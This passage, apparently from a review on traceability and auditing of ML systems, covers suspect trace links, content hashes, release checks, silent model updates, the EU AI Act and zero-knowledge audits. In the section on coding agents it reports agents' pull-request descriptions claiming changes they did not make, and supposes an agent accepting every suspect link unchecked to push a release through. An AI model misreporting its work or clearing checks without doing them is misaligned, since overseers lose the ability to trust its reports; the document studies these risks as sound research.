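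1. An engineer edits one stakeholder requirement. Its link to the system requirement becomes suspect, and a reviewer judges it invalid.
2. The engineer rewrites the system requirement to fit. All four of its links become suspect.
3. The reviewer finds three of them valid, but one test no longer checks the new wording.
4. The engineer changes that test, and the reviewer approves its link.

One edit led to two more edits and six judgements. The work exposed a test that no longer served its purpose, but a team with thousands of links could fall behind quickly. IBM also notes that the status doesn't show whether a link should exist or has the right type. PTC's *Managing Suspect Trace Relationships* describes a similar tool, which can mark links automatically but relies on people to clear them.

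A tool can detect the change with content hashes, much as Koch proposes. Requiem's *Fingerprints and Change Detection* describes such a tool for requirements stored as text files. When an engineer links a detailed requirement to a broader one, Requiem stores a hash of the broader requirement's text and tags in the detailed requirement's file. If someone edits the broader requirement, the link becomes suspect. When someone reviews and accepts the link, Requiem stores the new hash.

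The bank could do the same for its card by storing model 31's hash, `a83f16`, with the sentence about the gap. Model 32 has a different hash, say `c90d4b`, so the sentence would be marked suspect when the bank retrained the model. The mark would show somebody which sentence to check, whereas DocML only offered links, and its users repaired no more planted errors than people who didn't use it.

Flagging suspect links only helps if reviewers have the patience to check them. In Requiem, even an added blank line raises a false alarm, and a single command accepts every suspect link at once. Nirujan and colleagues report a similar problem with software that monitors deployed models, which some teams ignore or turn off because it sends too many unhelpful alerts. IBM reduces false alarms by letting teams choose which fields to check for changes.

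### Checks that block a release

A suspect mark has no effect if nobody looks at it, so a team can block a release while any link is marked suspect. Requiem returns an error code in that case, which a short script can use to stop the build. According to Nirujan and colleagues, Butt and colleagues apply such checks at several stages, from data preparation to operation. Missing evidence blocks the model, as it does in Nweke and Yeng's system.

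For the loan model, the check could work like this:

1. Compute the hash of the model that the bank is about to deploy.
2. Find an evaluation run that used a model with this hash.
3. Check that the gap in that run is within 3 points.
4. Check that the model card gives the same gap.
5. Check that the head of credit risk approved this hash after the evaluation.

Model 32 would fail at step 2, because run 213 used `a83f16`. The evaluation took two minutes in May, so the bank could easily run it again. If the new gap were 3.4 points, step 3 would stop the release.

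This check runs only when the bank releases a model, so it would miss a member of staff changing the cut-off on the live system from 20% to 18%. It would also miss a change in the applicants. If many more pensioners with small incomes began to apply, the gap could grow while every hash still matched. To detect this, the bank would have to repeat the evaluation on recent loans, but it may take months or years to learn which borrowers repay. Nirujan and colleagues list such delays among the main obstacles to monitoring models in use.

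### Names and hashes

If the bank's card links to "the current loan model", the link leads to model 31 in May and model 32 in September, although nobody has edited the link. A link to the hash `a83f16` always leads to model 31. Software can use the hash to detect that the card describes a different model from the one in use, but the hash doesn't keep the card up to date.

A Git tag, such as "v2.1", can be changed to point to different code, even though programmers usually refer to releases by tag and assume that the code will stay the same. Zacchiroli (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, found 10.2 million altered tags in 189,000 repositories, less than 0.1% of the 328 million repositories in the study. In Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, 32 packages referred to altered tags, and seven of them had confirmed build errors. Zacchiroli recommends referring to commit hashes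 instead.

Companies that sell access to AI models often point an existing model name to a new version, so that customers get improvements without changing their code. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how well such companies disclose changes. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users without public disclosure. The change could be to the model's weights, its standing instructions, its safety filters or the rules for choosing which model answers a request.

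One assessment scored nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts that mostly run other companies' models. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results. Only two published a list of which dated version each general model name currently refers to. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model in the safety evaluation.

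OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers could request a dated version, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results, so an auditor can't tell from the card exactly which model was tested.

Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their study can't show how often silent updates happen. One person assigned the scores, although a co-author then checked the evidence for each. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies disclose any change to instructions, filters or routing within a fixed period, and repeat safety evaluations when a model's capabilities change by more than a set amount.

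One of the hosts, Replicate, already identifies each version by a content hash and keeps old versions available, which shows that the idea is practical. But outsiders can't compute the hash of a secret model, so they would have to trust the company, or an auditor with access to its systems, to confirm that the model in use has the published hash.

### Azarang's four conditions

A hash of the weights does not cover other settings that may affect the system's behaviour. In the preprint *From Traceability to Justifiability*, independent researcher Azarang (2026) sets out four conditions that should hold when a team moves an AI system from testing into use.

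| Condition | What it requires | How the bank could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact continuity | The team deploys exactly the file it tested | Test model 31 and deploy model 32 |
| Behavioural continuity | The code, model, instructions, tools and settings also match those in the test | Deploy model 31 with a cut-off of 18% instead of 20% |
| Evidence continuity | The evidence comes from this combination and not an earlier one | Reuse run 213 to support model 32 |
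| Authority continuity | Someone entitled to do so approved this combination, at the right point in relation to the evidence | Approve model 32 before anyone tests it |

Some settings, such as the environment name, should differ between testing and use, so the team has to list in advance which differences should block a release. Otherwise every release would fail the second condition.

Azarang then read the documentation of 47 platforms to find out what they record by default. Twenty build and release software, and 27 serve models or run AI agents. None recorded a hash covering the full combination of model, instructions, tools and settings. Sixteen of the 27 gave the combination a version number instead, which has the same weakness as other names. On Google's Vertex AI, for example, a saved version of an agent can't change, but it stores the addresses of files, not their contents. Azarang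 also cites a 2024 study of Hugging Face in which 41% of changes to models' weights showed up in neither the name nor the documentation.

In a second study, Azarang examined 30 public software projects on GitHub, 15 of which had adopted tools for signing their releases. Seven of the 15 published only source code on their release pages, so Azarang had no finished program there to check a signature against. Those programs may carry valid signatures on other sites, which Azarang did not examine. Azarang could check seven other projects, and five of them had valid signed links from start to finish. Signing seems to work fairly well where people can check it, though the sample is tiny.

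The survey covers only what the documentation describes, not what the platforms do. Azarang used AI models for both rounds of grading, and on the 27 model and agent platforms the two rounds agreed on only 78 of 108 grades. The main finding is firmer, because the second round was done without sight of the first and also found no platform that recorded the full hash by default. In the GitHub study, Azarang added the rule about source-only releases after the grading, and this rule changed nine results from a measured grade to "undetermined".

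The missing hash should be a small problem for the bank. Azarang notes that if a team keeps fixed versions of the model, instructions and tools in its code repository, the ordinary hash of the code covers them too. The bank could store model 31's hash and the 20% cut-off in Git, so that one commit hash identifies the whole combination. A company whose agent calls another company's model can't do this, because that model may change without notice.

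### Code written by AI agents

When an agent writes code, the user's request is often the best record of why the code exists. If someone at the bank asked an agent to "bring down wrong refusals for over-60s" and it wrote `weight_errors`, that request links the function to requirement 12. But *Codetations* (2025) notes that developers typically don't attach such conversations to the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that if a record of which code a machine wrote exists only in the programmer's editor, it can disappear before the code is merged into the main project.

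In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) saved every session in which Claude wrote all 21,000 lines of a program in response to 678 instructions. The saved sessions made it possible to trace pieces of code to a particular instruction, a discovery during the work or the agent correcting itself. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, its tests later caught a real error before the code reached Git, so an auditor with only the commit history would not see these errors. However, this was one project with one user, and language models did much of the classification.

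Agents also describe their changes, and an auditor might use those descriptions as links. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared 23,247 descriptions with the submitted code. Their software flagged 406 (1.7%) as clearly mismatched, and the rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. People classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions, and the most common fault (45%) was claiming a change that the agent had not made.

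In a hand-checked sample, 74% of the software's flags were correct, but it found only 55% of the real mismatches. If those rates hold for the whole set, the true share of mismatches is about 2.4%. Reviewers accepted only 115 of the 406 flagged changes into a project, and these made up 0.6% of all accepted changes. The data end in August 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so a typical description is probably a decent starting point for an auditor, though it doesn't prove that the change happened.

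However, agents could remove the main cause of link decay. Banerjee and colleagues write that people often postpone or skip updates to links, whereas an agent can check the affected links after every change with little effort. *TraceCoder* (2026) presents an agent that saves the history of each piece of code as it works, including the test failures that led to each revision. The history took up more than five times as much space as the code, but text needs little storage.

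Other agents maintain documents. Those in *READU* (2026) check a project's introductory documentation for errors whenever the code changes and repair any they find. They outperformed an earlier tool on 6,000 commits. In *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026), a language model suggested README updates for code changes where developers had not updated the file. Developers later made 21.5% of the suggested updates themselves. The share of useful suggestions is probably higher, because a maintainer also approved of some that nobody had acted on.

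Recovering links from scratch is still error-prone, as Banerjee and colleagues' results show. Updating them should be easier, because the agent has the old link and the change to work from. For the bank's retraining, an agent could rerun `evaluate.py`, copy the new gap into the card and ask the head of credit risk for a new approval. These steps require little judgement, and agents will probably do them more reliably than busy people. But an agent told to get a release through might accept every suspect link without checking any. To prevent this, the bank could let agents propose updates but not clear the suspect marks, and require a fresh test result for every figure in the card.

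### A field study

Nirujan and colleagues found that few of the 44 studies they reviewed showed long-term use in production, so it's still unclear which of these methods keeps links correct for years. To find out, researchers could recruit 60 machine-learning projects at several companies and randomly assign 20 to carry on as usual, 20 to use suspect marks and 20 to use hashes with release checks. In half of each group's projects, agents would also propose updates to links and documents.

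The study would need to last about two years, long enough for most teams to retrain their models several times and for some of the original developers to leave. Every three months, outside reviewers would pick ten links or model card statements from each project and check them against the system in use. The researchers would record how many were wrong, how long they had been wrong, how many hours the teams spent on maintenance and how often managers overrode a blocked release.

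Each round would cover 200 links per group. If links failed independently, that would usually be enough to distinguish a group with 20% false links from one with 10%. But one retraining can break a dozen links at once, so the researchers would have to combine several rounds and compare whole projects. They should also make a few harmless changes that break known links, without telling the teams. If agents cleared the resulting suspect marks without repairing the links, a low count of suspect links would be little evidence that the links were correct.

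## Do trace links help auditors hold developers to account?

If the bank repairs every link after the retraining, an auditor can get from the model card to the test, the model and the approval in a few minutes. This makes the bank easier to examine, but it is accountable only if somebody can question it and judge its answers. Critics of document-based audits object that the bank writes its own records, that outsiders rarely see them, and that nothing has to happen when an auditor finds a fault.

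### The case for links

Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) treats traceability as a way to put accountability into practice. For Kroll, it means establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, well enough to explain why it behaves as it does. Suppose model 31 refused a 67-year-old in June. A log can show the refusal, and the record of run 212 can show how the bank trained the model, but neither explains why the bank would accept a gap of up to 3 points.

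Without such records, the auditor has to rely on what staff remember. Azarang notes that auditing standards rank answers to questions as weak evidence, which auditors should combine with inspecting records or repeating the work. Trace links make both easier by leading the auditor to the right files.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage procedure for using these records. The procedure is for a developer's own audit team, which examines a system before launch and can recommend abandoning it.

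| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide what to examine and think about who might be harmed | The product team's requirements and principles; an ethical review and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built the system and how its parts fit together | A list of the people involved, a system overview, interview notes |
| Artifact collection | Gather the records of development | A checklist, model cards, and datasheets for the data |
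| Testing | Look for failures, starting with the most serious risks | Test results and a chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what to change | A plan for reducing risks, a design history file, a summary report |

The design history file comes from the medical-device industry, where makers must keep evidence of how they designed and checked each product. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so.

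Raji and colleagues favour internal auditors partly because an outside auditor can usually only send inputs to a finished model and read its outputs, while training data and intermediate models remain trade secrets. An outsider could send the bank thousands of invented applications and compare the refusals by age, but could not calculate the rate in requirement 12, because invented applicants never repay or default.

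The framework's worked example uses an invented consultancy and two invented clients, one of which wants a photo booth that detects smiles. The example shows how the stages fit together, but it doesn't test whether they uncover more faults than an ordinary review. An apparent error in it also illustrates how trace links could help. It describes CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, as 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned. These figures are almost certainly reversed, because most of the celebrities have light skin. A reader who could follow a link from the figures to the photographs would quickly notice the mistake.

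### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires much of this documentation for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's loan model would qualify.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to write technical documentation showing that the system complies with the Act. The developer must write it before the system goes on the market or into use, and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the contents, which *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) summarizes under nine headings, from the system's purpose and development to its performance, risks and monitoring after release.

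Several entries in Annex IV resemble the bank's trace links. The developer must record the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how it was selected. The file must also describe the tests, including those for potentially discriminatory effects, and contain test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. At the bank, this would cover the choice of 3 points, dataset version 7 and the result of run 213. However, Annex IV doesn't require a hash or similar link between a test report and a specific trained model, so an auditor could have every document on the list and still not know whether run 213 tested the model in use.

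Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. For credit scoring, the Act leaves the exact fields to the developer. Logging the model's hash and the cut-off with every decision would be much more useful than logging only the decisions, because an auditor could then see when somebody at the bank changed the cut-off from 20% to 18%.

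The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody can know how regulators will use these files or how often they will find them inadequate. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

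Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment. Depending on the system, the developer or a third party may carry it out (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024, *Compliance Cards*). For credit scoring, the developer does it, so the bank would assess its own model. *Compliance Cards* also cites an official estimate that reviewing the documents for an AI safety component would take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. An auditor could follow existing trace links in that time but would struggle to recover missing ones.

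Lucaj and colleagues offer separate documentation templates for data, models and applications. An application's document refers to those of its models and datasets, so each team describes only its own work. They also recommend treating each version of a document as fixed, which would let an auditor reconstruct what a developer knew at a given date. The researchers filled in the templates for real examples and interviewed 15 people about them, but no developer has yet had to defend such documentation under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules.

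### What teams can show an auditor

Many teams would struggle to produce this documentation. Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, interviewed 14 people in the EU who worked with personal data or high-risk systems. Ten worked in data or engineering roles, several of them at banks, and four handled legal and compliance matters in the audit industry. The researchers asked about real problems and hypothetical situations, including a team having to prepare for an audit.

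Most of the engineers could show some evidence, such as accuracy checks or examples of bias tests, but not a continuous record from data collection to the deployed model. One said the team could show what it had tested last month but not what had happened at every step. A data scientist at a bank joked that reconstructing a dataset's history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". Others found during audits that descriptions of the same system differed slightly between the code repository, notebooks and internal wiki.

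Their tools recorded what had changed between versions but not why, so when someone asked why a model used a certain field, staff often had to work out the answer afterwards. This is the "detective work" of the title. The same data scientist spent weeks each year writing a 200-page compliance report that put the technical work into plain language. Another engineer's team drew diagrams of where its data came from only after something had gone wrong.

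Records written for an audit are worse evidence than records kept during the work, even if everyone is honest. By the time of the audit, the team knows which answer would look good, and the person who made the decision may have left. An auditor at the bank should therefore check whether the reason for the 3-point limit was written down before or after the first test result.

The interviews can't show how common these problems are. Wang, Groth and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and events, mostly from large companies, and had no access to the systems they discussed. Smaller companies may well have poorer records, since several participants said only large organizations could afford to build their own compliance tools.

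A team can avoid some of the investigative work by starting from the auditor's questions. Helmer, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI Engineering*, did this with a company of more than 1,500 people that provides software to German health insurers. They used a catalogue of what an auditor should check about an AI system, published by Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. The catalogue has 242 requirements, far too many to give a development team as a task list.

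The researchers and experienced employees turned the requirements into tasks that developers could do during a project. They assigned each task to one of the company's seven project levels, from the first idea to full production, and then merged similar tasks within a level, which left 82. They then rewrote the tasks as questions for the team to decide. For example, "Analyse your training data for bias" became a question about whether bias could be a problem in the data and what the team should do about it.

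For each question, the team fills in a decision record, which is a trace link that also gives the reason for the decision. It contains the decision, the arguments for and against it, the people involved, and the related requirements and artifacts.

Two new projects at the company tried the records. In one, the team realized during the design stage that its planned system would reach the third of four levels of autonomy and leave people with little control. The team discussed the dangers and took them into account in the system's architecture, so the records were useful before anyone had written much code. But neither project had reached an audit, so Helmer and colleagues can't say whether the records help auditors. Merging 242 requirements into 82 tasks could also make a later audit harder, because an auditor with three questions might find only one vague answer.

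### Following the references in model cards

Outside auditors often have to rely on what a developer publishes. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured how much more they can find by following the references in a model card. The study searched 77 documents about 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers, for information on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. These included whether people consented to the use of their data, the data's licences, the pay of the workers who labelled it and the carbon dioxide produced by training.

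ES-Trace stores the documents in a graph whose nodes are publishers, models and documents. Links join each publisher to its models, each model to the documents that its card or metadata refers to, and related models, such as two releases or sizes, to each other. Each link to a document also records whether the reference came from structured metadata or the card's text, and whether the publisher wrote the document. ES-Trace follows references for only one step, so every document is linked directly to the model under audit.

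A language model, Gemma 4 31B, then answers five yes-or-no questions about each aspect in each document:

1. Does the document mention the aspect at all?
2. Does it go beyond asserting that the developer considered it?
3. Does it name a specific object, process or party?
4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it give something to check, such as a link or a figure?

The score is the number of yeses before the first no. Gemma must quote a passage for each yes, and software checks that the passage appears in the document.

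| Documents included | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The model card alone | 1.77 |
| Plus the publisher's documents named in metadata | 2.58 |
| Plus the publisher's documents linked in the card's text | 2.71 |
| Plus documents by other organizations | 2.82 |

A model's score for an aspect is the highest score that any of its documents receives, so adding documents could not have lowered the mean, but the size of the increase is still informative. About three-quarters of the increase came from metadata, which software can follow without interpreting the card. The share of cases with no information fell from 55% to 34%.

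To check Gemma's scores, two of the researchers scored 230 document-aspect pairs without seeing its answers. Both independently scored 80 of the pairs and gave the same score on 79% of them. Gemma agreed with them on 69% of those 80. Across all 230, Gemma's agreement with the researchers was 76% after adjusting for how they chose the sample. The averages are probably sound, but an auditor who cares about one score should read the quoted passage.

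Following references also reversed the overall trend in disclosure between releases. Counting only changes of at least three points on an aspect, Xu and colleagues found 14 declines and 7 improvements from the cards alone, but 7 declines and 16 improvements with the other documents included. A decline can also be invisible in the cards. None of the OLMo cards mentions emissions, while the technical reports give about 70 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the first OLMo and 154 for OLMo 2, but no figure for OLMo 3.

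However, some references led to evidence about the wrong model or version.

| Model under audit | Problem with the evidence |
|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | The paper gives emissions only for the two smaller versions |
| Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeQwen1.5 | The linked code pages now describe Qwen3 models |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | The metadata points to a paper on an earlier method |
| StarCoder | The licence evidence describes the data for StarCoder2 |
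| Code Llama 34B | The card reports 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide for nine models, and the paper 228.55 tonnes for twelve |

StarCoder2-15B received full marks for emissions that nobody had published, and two of the 16 improvements came from the wrong DeepSeek paper. Correcting these mistakes barely changes the averages, but an auditor usually has to judge one model rather than the average of 26. The bank's card has the same weakness when it cites run 213 for model 32.

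The scores measure what developers disclose, not whether they acted well. StarCoder's paper gets 5 out of 5 for fair wages because it reports that workers earned $7.30 an hour. An auditor would still have to check payment records to confirm that wage and decide whether it was fair. For each of the three aspects concerning workers' pay, conditions and legal employment, between 58% and 85% of the models had no information even with every reference included, and better links can't supply information that was never published.

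### Checking a model without seeing it

A developer may refuse to show an auditor the evidence because the weights are a trade secret or the data are private. A zero-knowledge proof can get round this by letting one party convince another that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system for using such proofs in audits, and their main example is a bank's credit-risk model.

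For model 31, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The bank converts the model into a circuit, a long series of additions and multiplications, and gives the auditor a hash that covers the circuit and the weights.
2. The bank and the auditor agree on a set of approved applications, and a single root hash fixes the contents of the set.
3. The bank runs the model on an application and produces a proof along with the risk score.
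4. The auditor checks the proof against the two hashes, using a key from the bank.

The proof establishes that the bank knows secret weights $w$ for which

$$C(x, w) = y$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $x$ is the application and $y$ is the risk score. The software encodes every step of the calculation in a polynomial, and the auditor's program checks its value at a few points. If the bank had cheated at any step, some of those values would almost certainly be wrong. If it had used different weights, the proof would not match the hash.

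Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a small neural network with about 7,800 weights, trained on German credit data. Proving one prediction took 0.74 seconds and checking the proof took 0.15 seconds on a desktop computer. The same prediction takes about 7 millionths of a second without a proof, so proving it is roughly 100,000 times slower. Still, the bank could prove the risk scores of all 10,000 test borrowers in about two hours, and the auditor could check them in 25 minutes, which seems practical for an annual audit.

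Those proofs would cover only the scores. To calculate the gap, the auditor would also need to know each borrower's age and whether they repaid. If the bank wanted to hide that information too, it would have to prove that it had correctly counted the mistaken refusals. The researchers leave proofs about fairness to future work.

Proving outputs takes much longer for large models. One cited system took 22 seconds to produce a single token from a language model with 7 billion weights, and it gives weaker guarantees than a full proof. Developers can save time by proving only a random sample of outputs. They can also run the model on trusted hardware, which took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as ordinary processing in the cited tests, but the auditor must then trust the chip's maker. The paper's figures for sampling need care, because proving one in 1,000 of the credit model's predictions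 apparently takes less time than running the model with no proofs. The test was probably so short that it didn't happen to sample any predictions.

A proof also has to use rounded numbers, with relative errors of up to about 0.1%. An applicant with a risk of 20.01% could therefore be placed below the bank's 20% cut-off. The researchers advise checking that the error is small enough for the rule in question.

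A more serious problem is that the bank could use a different model for real customers, since the proof applies only to the model whose hash the auditor received. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a test. To rule this out, the auditor needs separate evidence of which model is running, such as a signed log or a report from trusted hardware.

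Secrecy can also hide the fault from an auditor. The auditor of requirement 12 found the selection bias in version 7 by looking at the dataset, and even a flawless zero-knowledge proof of the 2.1-point gap would not have revealed it.

### Objections to audits based on documents

The strongest reason for doubt is that the audited company writes the records. Hashes don't help if a file was false from the start, and some audit tools have the same weakness. Marino and colleagues wrote a program that predicts whether a system complies with the AI Act, using mostly yes-or-no entries that the developer and its suppliers fill in. It could save an honest company a lot of time, but it would not detect false entries.

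Trace links make lying harder in some cases. To hide a gap of 3.4 points, the bank would have to falsify the counts in run 213 as well as the model card, and an auditor who reran `evaluate.py` on the same model and data would get different counts. Omitting results would be harder to detect. The bank could test ten models on a private computer, log only the best result and give the auditor a complete set of genuine links for that one. No check on the logged files would reveal the other nine tests.

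Trace links don't help outside auditors when they lead to confidential files, such as some of those behind OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. But public records can be enough to catch some faults. Azarang describes a release pipeline in which the field meant to identify the tested system was empty in all 14 test records. The pipeline's own checks missed this, but an outside program found it by reading the published files, and the fault was gone within a week.

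The same program could give other outsiders a modest way to check a developer's promises. It grades a release from 0 (no check) to 4 (a test result and an approval that both refer to the hash of what the team tested). It gives one grade for the checks the developer has set up and another for the evidence the developer has published. If the second grade is lower, an outsider can ask the developer why. Outsiders can't grade a developer that publishes nothing, however good its internal records are.

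Regulators will have much better access. The AI Act lets them obtain a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data. They can also demand the source code if they need it and other ways of checking have proved insufficient. Journalists, researchers and refused applicants have no such right, so they will depend on regulators' staff and priorities. OpenAI's pilot gives access only to selected assessors.

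An auditor with full access to the records may still be unable to change what the company does. In the internal audits that Raji and colleagues describe, auditors work for the company they examine and report mainly to its managers, who can launch the system whatever the summary report says. The researchers present internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny, partly because the documents could later help an external auditor if the company hands them over.

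Under the AI Act, a regulator will be able to require a developer to correct or withdraw a system, and breaches of the duties for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Trace links could make these powers easier to use. If the bank's log showed a gap of 3.4 points on Monday and a signed approval on Tuesday, the head of credit risk could hardly claim that nobody knew about the gap.

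Being held to account probably also leads developers to keep better trace links. Most of the people Wang, Groth and colleagues interviewed said they took care over data partly because of audits, legal duties and fear of fines. Some saw approval as something they had to get only once. One compliance specialist described teams that felt free to do whatever they wanted between reviews. If companies keep good links mainly because they might be punished for bad ones, requiring links without checking them will produce a lot of paperwork but little accountability.

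### A trial with auditors

Experiments on trace links have so far tested engineers fixing or extending software, not auditors checking a developer's claims. A trial with auditors would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could recruit 90 auditors and ask each to check the same ten claims about an invented but realistic system. Four of the claims would be false because, for example, a figure came from an earlier model or a script divided by the wrong number of borrowers.

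All the auditors would receive the same documents, code and data. Thirty would get no links, 30 would get correct links, and 30 would get a set with some links to the wrong version. The last group matters because a set of links that looks complete might make auditors less careful. The researchers would count the false claims each auditor caught, the true claims each wrongly rejected, and the hours each spent.

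Each group would have 120 chances to catch a false claim. If auditors without links caught half of them and auditors with correct links caught 70%, the trial would probably detect the difference, even allowing for differences in auditors' skill. The trial should also include a few faults that no link could expose, such as unlogged tests, to see whether auditors with links become overconfident.

Finding a fault is only part of accountability, so researchers would also have to follow real audits. The AI Act could allow this from December 2027. A regulator that planned to inspect 100 credit-scoring systems could choose 50 at random and require their developers to link every test result to a model's hash and a signed approval. Developers of the other 50 would submit the ordinary documentation. A year later, the regulator would count the faults that inspectors had found in each group and how many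 of them developers had corrected. If inspectors found more faults in the systems with links but developers corrected no more of them, the regulator would do better to spend its money on enforcement than on more detailed records.
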